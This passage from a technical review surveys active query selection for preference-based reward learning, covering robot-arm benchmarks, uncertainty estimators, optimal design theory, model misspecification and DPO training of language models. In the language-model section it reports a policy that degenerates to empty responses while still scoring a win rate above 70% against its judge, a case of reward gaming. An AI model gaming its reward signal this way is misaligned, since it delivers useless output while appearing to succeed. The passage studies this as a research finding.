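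The number of answers collected before active selection begins also matters. On Halfcheetah-random, disagreement's lead was largest with 50 initial random queries and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few to train a useful ensemble, and that 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection.

### Eight datasets where the reward matters

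Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets because policies trained on D4RL can perform well even when the rewards are wrong. They recorded a simulated robot arm as it learned each of eight tasks, and stopped recording when it succeeded about half the time. An offline policy trained without a reward closed a box 0.5% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained with the true reward. On the lever task, the rates were 1.3% and 98%.

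One comparison of random selection with OPRL's disagreement rule used six runs and a rater that reports close pairs as ties. Disagreement had the higher success rate on six of the eight tasks with 500 queries and on four with 1,000. Its average success rate across the tasks was 42.5% with 500 queries, against 40.4% for random selection, and 43.0% with 1,000, against 43.8%. Its largest lead was 14 points, on the sweeping task with 500 queries, but it trailed by 5 points on that task with 1,000.

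Other choices had far larger effects. Training the reward model for 5,000 passes over the answers instead of 300 raised the average success with random queries from 40% to 57%. An undertrained reward model could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of query selection in many papers on the subject.

Choi and colleagues propose a way of choosing pairs that needs no uncertainty estimate. The rater compares each new clip with the middle clip in a ranked list, then with the middle clip of the better or worse half, and so on until the new clip has a place. The list also implies answers for pairs that nobody compared, so each answer yields about 11 training pairs. The rater sees about one new clip for every two answers, compared with two new clips per answer when the pairs are separate and random.

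The ranked list helped most when combined with a different preference formula, in which the probability of preferring a clip is its share of the two clips' total reward, without the exponentials. The table shows average success over the eight tasks with 500 answers.

| Preference formula | Random pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40% | 46% |
| Share of the total reward | 54% | 75% |

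Adding disagreement to the ranked lists improved results on two of the three tasks tried. It hurt results on the third, possibly because it picked too many similar clips.

Mu and colleagues gave two figures, 14% and 57%, for CLARIFY's baseline on the dial task. On a dial dataset of the same quality and with the same number of queries (1,000), Choi and colleagues measured 59% for random selection and 51% for disagreement. This makes 57% more plausible, although the two studies' simulated raters handled close pairs differently.

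### Asking about value instead of reward

To find queries that bear on the best policy, *OPRIDE* fits two reward models to different resamples of the answers, then trains a value function for each on the recorded data. Because a value function counts future rewards, it takes account of where a clip leads. For two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the rule maximises

$$\big|\,(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1))-(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

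Suppose $V_1$ gives the two clips 10 and 4, while $V_2$ gives them 5 and 8. The functions disagree about which clip is better, and the score is $|6-(-3)|=9$. If $V_2$ instead gave them 5 and −1, the score would be 0, since both functions would put the first clip 6 ahead.

The researchers tested the rule on robot-arm tasks with only ten queries and five runs. They also reduced the weight on future rewards where the value estimates were most uncertain, and did this for all three rules below to isolate the effect of query selection. The scores are normalised returns.

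| Task | Random | Disagreement | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press with wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Selecting pairs by disagreement beat random selection on three of the seven tasks, and its average score was about the same. The value rule scored highest on all seven, though it led by only half a point on the button task. About two thirds of its total gain over random selection came from peg insertion and sweeping. Ten answers are too few to determine a whole reward function, so a rule that uses them to learn the parts that affect the policy has a large advantage.

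The researchers also ran the zero-reward test on seven tasks from the same benchmark. In the datasets for these tasks, only 5% of the recordings come from a competent policy with added noise. In the rest, the agent takes random actions most of the time.

| Task | Zero reward | OPRL, disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
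| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push with wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRL's learned reward did worse than no reward on six of the seven tasks. This may be partly because OPRL had a smaller query budget. The paper gives the total as ten queries but describes one initial query and three rounds of one query each for OPRL, which makes four. Even OPRIDE's learned reward added almost nothing on the push task. On soccer, a policy trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, about the same as OPRIDE's 45.4.

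On the push and hammer tasks, OPRIDE gained about 25 points when the number of queries rose from 10 to 20, but gained little beyond 30. On coffee push, 10 queries were enough.

Over ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, IDRL (Lindner and colleagues' rule for identifying the best policy) averaged 57.0, and OPRL averaged 30.4. The two leading methods both choose queries by their effect on the policy. This is consistent with the corridor experiments, in which IDRL beat random selection and information gain.

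The *OPRIDE* experiments also included five Atari games with 15 human raters, who each answered 50 queries per game. OPRIDE scored highest on all five, including 257 on Breakout against 126 for OPRL, and 13,535 on Q*bert against 7,925. The paper states that OPRIDE's own rule selected the queries, so it's unclear whether the other methods selected their own. There was no random baseline, so the results don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

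Learning from recorded behaviour before asking any queries can also reduce the number needed. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first learn from the unlabelled data which future states different policies would reach, then use raters' answers to search for the policy people prefer. They report that this takes fewer answers than existing offline methods.

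## The uncertainty estimate and the number of reward features

Shin and colleagues found that, on fixed datasets, selecting pairs by disagreement beat random selection on 14 of 16 tasks when they measured disagreement with an ensemble, but on only four when they used dropout. Zhou and Biyik's five-way comparison, from September 2026, used the same datasets, simulated rater and selection rule (information gain) for every method, so it isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate. A second study that month varied the number of quantities the reward depends on.

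### Five ways to estimate uncertainty

Zhou and Biyik's experiments used a reward model with two layers of 64 units, which has about 5,400 weights for the simulated cheetah. Even a Gaussian distribution over that many weights has a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries, so each method uses an approximation.

The deep ensemble consists of five separately trained networks. Dropout uses a single network, switches off a random 30% of it for each prediction, and estimates uncertainty from the spread of 100 predictions.

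The Laplace approximation trains one network, then measures the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. High curvature means that the raters' answers determine a weight well. The method draws 100 networks from a bell curve whose variance in each direction is one over the curvature, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

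Last-layer sampling trains the whole network but estimates uncertainty only for the final layer's weights, of which there are about 65. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each combination of weights in proportion to its probability given the raters' answers. The resulting distribution doesn't have to be bell-shaped, but it leaves out uncertainty in the earlier layers.

PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik's own method, first trains the network on eight answered pairs and records the weights along the way. It finds the 200 directions in which the weights moved most and describes every candidate network by its position along them. A bell curve over 200 numbers needs a table of only 40,000 entries. The extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, then updates the centre $\mu$ of the bell curve after each answer:

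$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + K\,(y - \hat p),$$

where $y$ is the answer, $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of that answer, and $K$ sets how far each coordinate moves. $K$ is larger where the bell curve is wide and shrinks when the prediction is confident. The filter uses each answer once, whereas the other methods retrain on all the answers after every query. A run of 60 queries took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 13 hours with last-layer sampling, which would keep a human rater waiting about 13 minutes between questions.

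### Which estimates made selection worthwhile

The 12 datasets came from the D4RL collection and covered walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. The simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula and answered 5% to 15% of queries incorrectly. After each answer, Zhou and Biyik measured the log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out pairs. They scored each run by the normalised area under the resulting learning curve, which is larger when the log-likelihood rises early as well as when it ends high.

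They ran each method with 12 random seeds and used one-sided bootstrap tests to check whether active selection beat random selection. Cohen's $d$ in the table is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The last two columns, calculated from the reported differences, show how far each version fell short of PreferenceEKF with active selection.

| Estimator | Active minus random | p-value | Cohen's $d$ | Shortfall, active | Shortfall, random |
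|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 4.93 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 1.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most, raising its score by 0.12 over random queries. But PreferenceEKF scored 0.16 higher than the ensemble when both used random queries, so switching to PreferenceEKF would have helped more than choosing the ensemble's queries well.

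The ensemble had more room to improve than PreferenceEKF, which often started well ahead after the eight warm-up answers, possibly because ordinary training overfits so few examples. But the Laplace approximation started from a much lower score than the ensemble and gained only a third as much, so more room to improve did not always mean a larger gain.

Dropout may have failed because the reward model predicted answers too poorly to identify which ones would be informative. In a separate test with three seeds, Zhou and Biyik varied the number of dropout samples from 5 to 150. In four of the seven settings, the final log-likelihood was below −0.69, the score of a model that always predicts 0.5.

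An effect of 4.93 standard deviations is implausibly large for single runs on such different tasks, so each score probably averages one seed's results over all 12 datasets. If so, the tests show that the gains would probably recur with new seeds, but not that they would appear on other datasets. The tie for PreferenceEKF is also uncertain, because a test with 12 seeds per group would detect a true effect of 0.59 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. Even so, a gain of 0.01 would hardly matter in practice.

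The selection rule mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, active selection no longer beat random selection for either of the two best estimators. Disagreement did especially badly with PreferenceEKF on one pen dataset and the largest maze. Disagreement and entropy both favour pairs that are nearly tied, and the simulated rater answered those almost at random. Unlike the rater in B-Pref's count of ties, it could not call them equal.

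Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with crowd-sourced comparisons from real people, using the same 12 datasets and five seeds, and active selection no longer beat random selection with any estimator. None of the reward models predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters had different preferences, while each reward model assumes that all the answers come from one person.

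### From a few dimensions to many

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied a problem in which queries are hard to collect, because a person must try each setting of an assistive device, such as a powered exoskeleton, and say whether it was better than the previous one. The reward depends on outcomes such as energy use, and nobody knows beforehand what outcomes a setting will produce. Their system therefore learns a forward model, which predicts outcomes from settings, alongside the reward model. The reward model is a Gaussian process, so it can represent nonlinear preferences.

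They tested three selection rules on 30 simulated users, with eight control parameters and eight outcomes by default. One rule chose settings at random. Another chose them by mutual information (another name for information gain), calculated for the outcomes that the forward model predicted.

Their own rule, Boundary Lookahead, scores a query by its effect on other settings. It samples 4,000 settings and keeps 32 whose comparisons would be informative and whose outcomes are still uncertain. For each candidate query, it computes how each possible answer would update the two models and how much information the 32 settings would still offer afterwards. It picks the query that leaves the least information to gain. A query that resolves uncertainty about only one unusual setting scores low because it leaves the others as uncertain as before.

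Random selection needed 958 queries to reduce the error on held-out comparisons to 10%, mutual information needed 563, and Boundary Lookahead needed 413. At two minutes per query, Boundary Lookahead would take a person about 18 hours less than random selection, but it would still take almost 14 hours.

These counts depend heavily on the test pairs, a quarter of which differed by only 2% to 4% of the reward's full range. On pairs that differed by at least 8%, Boundary Lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 queries. On the easiest pairs, selecting by mutual information did worse than random selection.

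Park and Collins then varied the number of outcomes and control parameters together. With few dimensions, mutual information needed fewer queries than random selection. Its advantage shrank as they added dimensions, and at the highest number they tried, it needed more queries than random selection. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage throughout.

The likely reason is that a few hundred queries cannot cover a space with many dimensions. If each dimension has a low, a middle and a high range, two dimensions make 9 regions and eight make 6,561. With eight, most regions contain no queries, and the reward functions that fit the answers extrapolate to those regions differently. The mutual information rule favors queries where the reward functions' predictions differ, but an answer in one remote region reveals little about the others. Park and Collins also found that the forward model was less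 accurate with mutual information than with the other two rules, which is consistent with its queries covering the settings less evenly.

With noise, every rule needed more queries, but the relative advantage of both active rules over random selection increased. Random selection uses queries on pairs whose answers are mostly noise, and selecting by mutual information avoids those pairs. In these simulations, most errors occurred when the two rewards were close. The rater picked the worse option 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02 and 0.2% of the time when they differed by 0.08. The selection formula also included the true noise level, which an experimenter would have to estimate for a real person.

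As in other studies, a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy. After 1,000 queries, mutual information and Boundary Lookahead led to about equally good device settings. Boundary Lookahead did better only when Park and Collins restricted half of the control parameters to new ranges and chose settings again without further queries. They have not yet tested the system on people.

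### Optimal design and what theory guarantees

Statisticians had a theory of informative questions long before preference-based learning. Optimal experimental design chooses which measurements to take so that the results determine a model's parameters as precisely as possible. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the feature differences $\varphi_i$ of the queries so far add up to a matrix

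$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i \varphi_i\varphi_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix. The plausible weight vectors form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, with a volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$. D-optimal design, named after the determinant, chooses the queries that make $\det V$ largest. Adding one query multiplies it by $1 + \varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi$.

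The car has two features, speed and distance from the car ahead. With $\lambda = 1$ and three queries whose trajectories differ only by one unit of speed, $V$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so its determinant is 4. A fourth speed query would raise the determinant to 5, a one-unit distance query to 8, and the trade-off query $\varphi = (1, -1)$ to 9. The trade-off query would shrink the area of plausible weights by a third.

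Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if $n$ queries follow the D-optimal proportions, then $\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi$ is at most $d/n$ for every pair in the pool, where $d$ is the number of features. No other proportions give a lower worst case. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many queries for the same precision.

The determinant does not depend on the answers, so a program can choose a whole batch of queries before the rater answers any. The drawback is that it overvalues obvious pairs, because the score grows with the size of $\varphi$ however certain the answer is. (Researchers also use D-optimal design as a baseline for choosing which language model responses to label.)

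*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines D-optimal design with reinforcement learning. Its basic algorithm estimates the weights from the rater's answers, draws a random weight vector from a normal distribution around the estimate, trains a policy on that reward, and asks the rater to compare a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The random draw is a form of query generation, because it produces policies that would be best under different plausible rewards.

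They prove that a version of this algorithm designed purely for exploration finds, with high probability, a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{\kappa\, d^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features multiplies this figure by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/p(1-p)$ that any possible pair could have, where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first trajectory. It is about 10 if total rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. Because the formula omits the constants, it shows how the number of queries grows but not how many a given task needs.

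The proof assumes that the reward is exactly linear in known features, that the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives. The last assumption is strong, given how often runs in earlier experiments failed even with the true reward.

A second algorithm adds query selection. It collects trajectory pairs without asking raters about them until the determinant has grown by a fixed factor. It then picks pairs one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most, and stops once the chosen pairs are as informative as asking about every pair once. This greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in $\log\det V$.

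The second algorithm is guaranteed to have regret, the total shortfall in value while the agent learns, of at most about $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$ over $T$ rounds. This matches the basic algorithm's bound up to a constant. The proof does not show that selection reduces the number of queries. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues that, in the worst case, any method with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of queries proportional to $T$. Selection can therefore save a large share of the queries only on problems easier than the worst case.

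The experiment used a simulated cart balancing a pole, with ten runs per method. The version with D-optimal design reached the highest reward and used significantly fewer queries than the versions that queried every pair, which used at most 150. The comparison did not include a random subset of the same size, which might have done as well on a task this simple.

### When the model cannot represent the reward

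Information gain and D-optimal design measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, assuming the model has the right form. Park and Collins tested what happens when that assumption fails. When they replaced the Gaussian process with a linear reward model, the error levelled off above 10%, while the Gaussian process's error kept falling. Leaving out features that the simulated users cared about raised the error sharply, but adding irrelevant ones raised it only modestly. The Gaussian process tolerated some mismatch, with an error between 6.4% and 7.7% after 1,000 queries for four families of simulated users, only one of which matched its assumptions.

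A linear model cannot represent a curved reward however many answers it gets, but active selection can make its errors worse than random selection would. Suppose the driver from the earlier example likes going faster up to a speed of 8 and strongly dislikes anything above it. In ordinary driving the car rarely exceeds 8, so random pairs would mostly teach the model that faster is better, which is nearly always right. D-optimal design would compare speeds of 0 and 10, because a linear model's uncertainty about a pair grows with the difference between the features. Information gain would do the same if the sign of the weight were unknown. The rater prefers the parked car, so the model learns that slower is better. If the model also assumes that raters never make mistakes, this answer fixes the sign of the speed weight, and the rule never selects another question about speed.

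The model's form thus affects learning twice, once when the rule chooses the data and once when the model fits them. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analysed this double effect for models that predict a number. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the closest function that the model can represent, and $\hat f$ the function that it learns. The average squared error on the inputs where people will use the model is

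$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

The first term comes from the model's form, and no choice of data changes it. The second comes from limited or unsuitable data. The third is positive when the two errors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If the truth is 1 and the closest prediction the model can make is 2, a learned prediction of 2.5 has a squared error of 2.25, while a learned prediction of 1.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

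Tang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error. The bound rises as the training data differ more from the situations where people use the model. If a selection rule picks some common kind of input a tenth as often as it occurs in use, the bound can be ten times as high. They propose a rule that favours representative data and data likely to offset the model's errors, as well as informative data. In their experiments it did better than choosing by information alone. Hu and colleagues' rule of asking about recent behaviour also makes the queries more representative.

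Assuming more noise also helps. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that adaptive data collection tends to give biased results when the model has the wrong form, and that models which expect more variation in the observations reduce this bias. In the car example, a model that allowed for mistaken answers would lead to more pairs that test speed, and some of the later answers would contradict the first.

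The starting distribution over the weights can be wrong even when the model's form is right. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examines robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may pay attention to the laptop on the table and forget about the distance to other people. The robot then wrongly infers that distance to people does not matter. Suppose its starting distribution gives only a 1% chance that distance to people matters. A query that would settle this has an expected information gain of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the chance were 50%, so the rule ranks the most useful query low.

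Merker and colleagues correct the starting distribution over reward weights before the first query. They use an earlier method to detect which features the demonstrations taught well, and a language model to judge which are irrelevant to the task. The corrected distribution keeps the estimated weights of the well-taught features, treats all weights as equally likely for the neglected ones, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. The unchanged information-gain rule then selects queries mainly about the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when answering.

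In simulations of a robot arm with ten demonstrations and eight candidate features, four of which were irrelevant, the corrected distribution beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a study with people, the corrected distribution and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together.

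## Language models: choosing which pairs of responses to label

When the policy is a language model, a query is a prompt with two responses. The environment consists of the prompts, the model that responds to them, and the judge that compares the responses. In most experiments the judge is a program, either a large language model with instructions for comparing responses or a reward model already trained on human comparisons.

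A language model has been trained on a large share of the internet before anyone compares its responses, so even its first answers are usually readable and on topic. A rater can learn little from a simulated robot's first clips, so random selection starts from a much better pool of candidates with language models than in robotics.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning in this setting, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without straying far from the original model $p_0$:

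$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, KL a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the original probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

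$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Both responses in a query answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace a reward model, and training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before with the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta\log(p/p_0)$. Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ and training has made one response ten times as likely as it was and the other half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.46 and −0.14, so the model predicts that a rater prefers the first 65% of the time.

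### Early gains with small models

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined DPO with active selection. In each round, the current model wrote two responses to each of several thousand prompts, a selection rule picked 128 of these pairs, and GPT-4 chose the better response in each. The researchers then retrained the model from its original weights on all the labels collected so far.

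They tried two scores. The first is the entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt, which they estimated from eight sampled responses. The second is the margin, $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$, which is largest for pairs whose winner the reward model predicts most confidently. Favoring large margins is the opposite of disagreement and entropy selection, which choose pairs whose winner the reward model is uncertain about. The combined rule shortlists prompts by response entropy and then picks the pairs with the largest margins.

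The two tasks were finishing film reviews in a positive tone (IMDB) and summarising Reddit posts (TLDR), with models of about 800 million parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to that of the original model (IMDB) or to a human summary (TLDR), averaged over nine runs. The standard errors are about one percentage point or less, except for one entry, where it is 1.7.

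| Task | Labelled pairs | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| IMDB | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| IMDB | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| IMDB | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| TLDR | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| TLDR | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| TLDR | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| TLDR | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

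On IMDB, the margin rule did about as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768. The rules tied in the first round because the model had not yet changed from its starting point, so every implicit reward was zero and the margin rule could not rank the pairs.

Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that a confident prediction that turns out wrong produces a large update. That is true of a single pair, but it is doubtful that confident pairs produce larger updates on average. If the model gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the pair's weight in the update is 0.1 when the judge agrees and 0.9 when the judge disagrees. An evenly matched pair always has a weight of 0.5. Confident pairs would therefore have a larger average weight only if the model's confident predictions were wrong more than half the time.

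Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found that the combined rule worked on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that once the model predicts well, it already gets most of the large-margin pairs right, so the rule finds few remaining mistakes.

Their own rule works out how each pair would change the model's weights and prefers pairs that would change them in directions the earlier answers have not covered, much as D-optimal design does with features. It chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs per round and led to higher-scoring responses than random selection across two datasets and three models. But on one task with a larger model, the lead had almost vanished by the last round, and Lin and colleagues expect selection rules to differ less with larger models and noisier data. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the final responses,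 so the test could not detect whether a policy had merely learned that model's quirks.

Lin and colleagues also showed why the language model counts as part of the environment. They trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then gave both the same three sets of comparisons, and the set that helped one copy most helped the other least.

### A test with stronger models and several judges

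*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested the combined entropy and margin rule on newer models. It used three policies of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B) and one of 7 billion (Qwen2.5-7B). Each policy was first trained to imitate good responses, then trained with DPO on pairs of its own current responses. Each run lasted 625 steps with batches of 64, and random and active selection had the same labelling budget.

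The prompts came from Anthropic's HH data, which has separate sets for harmlessness and helpfulness, and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Each set had 10,000 examples. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an old and weak reward model, to GPT-5, and included Beaver, a reward model for safety, and Skywork, a strong general reward model.

The researchers measured the win rate, how often the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version. They also tested each policy on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to check whether training had damaged its general abilities. The table averages results over the three smaller models, with three runs for each. The GPT-5 row for UltraFeedback instead averages results from three sizes of GPT-5 judging the 7-billion-parameter model.

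| Prompts | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | 67% | 75% | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 84% | 97% | −9.7 | −1.1 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | 71% | 69% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 80% | 70% | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | 93% | 87% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
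| Helpfulness | Skywork | 75% | 68% | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | 77% | 56% | +1.1 | −2.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | 47% | 57% | −9.8 | −6.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 family | 55% | 50% | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Active selection had the higher win rate in only three rows, and in those rows some of the policies trained on randomly selected pairs had collapsed. Random selection had the higher win rate in every row where its training was stable. Across the 27 individual combinations of prompts, judge and model, random selection had the higher win rate in 17. If the two rules were equally good, random selection would do at least this well about 12% of the time.

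Some of random selection's leads over active selection are too large to be due to chance. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3 won 85% of its comparisons when trained on randomly selected pairs and 66% when trained on actively selected ones, with standard deviations of about one point. Other results are too noisy to show which rule is better. A typical standard deviation was about three points, and at that spread, reliably detecting a three-point gain would take around 16 runs of each rule.

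Oh and colleagues see protection against collapse as one possible use for active selection. On the harmlessness prompts, with DeBERTa as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points of accuracy with random selection and less than one with active selection. But active selection didn't prevent collapses on UltraFeedback. The standard deviation of the accuracy changes exceeded 10 points, a sign of at least one ruined run, in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and three with active selection. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about half the time.

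A policy can also have a high win rate after its responses have become useless. In one run with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B's test responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 it answered all 16 test prompts with an empty string. Its win rate was still above 70%.

Active selection took 181 seconds per round of querying and training, compared with 9 for random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not justify the extra time. They argue that a strong pretrained model only needs to change its style, and that its current responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it the new style. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit Lin and colleagues' view that the margin rule is poor. Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

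### Asking only about undecided pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reached a more favourable result with a different rule and a narrower goal. They wanted a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a fixed pool, whatever the size of the gap. The model estimates the reward difference for each pair, with a confidence interval around the estimate. If the interval lies wholly on one side of zero, the winner is already clear. The rule therefore scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the absolute value of the estimate, and selects the highest-scoring pair for labelling.

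| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width of interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule that uses only the width of the interval picks pair A, whose winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, which uses only the estimate, picks C. Zhao and Jun's rule picks B, where the winner is in doubt and the interval is still wide.

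Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width alone. Suppose a reward has $d$ separate features, all with a weight of 1 except the last, which has a small weight $\epsilon$, and each query tests one feature. A rule based on width alone keeps querying every feature until it has settled the last one, which takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops querying each feature once it is settled and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

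On Anthropic's HH data, they froze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained only a linear reward function on its internal representation of each response. They chose queries in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, each with a new split into training and test pairs. Reward functions trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted human choices on held-out pairs more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four active rules. With D-optimal design, accuracy rose quickly but then stalled, while with uncertainty sampling it rose slowly at first and almost caught up.

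They also tested whether the reward model could pick good responses. Another language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, the reward model chose one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. For each comparison, Zhao and Jun divided their rule's lead over a baseline by the baseline's lead over a randomly chosen response. If a random response scores 10, the baseline's choice scores 12 and their rule's choice scores 12.2, the reported improvement is 10%.

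On average, their rule beat all five baselines with both judges and at all three labelling budgets. The gains were largest over selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and queries the first one that looks undecided. They were smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero. All 50 seeds used the same 1,000 prompts and the same eight responses to each, so the intervals are a poor guide to how the rule would do on other prompts.

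An earlier comparison, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), favoured D-optimal design. It compared eight selection rules on both parts of the HH data with three language models, using five seeds and a reward model as the judge. Two D-optimal rules gave the best and most consistent reward models, and the other rules varied much more between runs. Their version multiplies each pair's contribution by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. A pair with an obvious winner therefore counts for little, which corrects the main weakness of the plain determinant. Zhao and Jun blame D-optimal design's late stall on its ignoring the answers, but their own formula for it contains the same factor, which depends on the answers.

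### Thirty models and four collections of prompts

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. Thirty language models from 12 families answered every prompt, which gave 435 possible pairs per prompt. An ensemble of small reward networks estimated the quality of each response, a selection rule picked one pair, and a large language model judged the pair. The researchers trained both a policy, using DPO, and a separate reward model on each set of labelled pairs.

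The table shows results for seven of their nine rules on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each figure is the improvement over the untrained starting model, in points out of 100. The policy score averages four benchmarks (mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general preference). The reward model score comes from RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise the better response.

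| How the rule picks a pair | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair whose winner is most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that may each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
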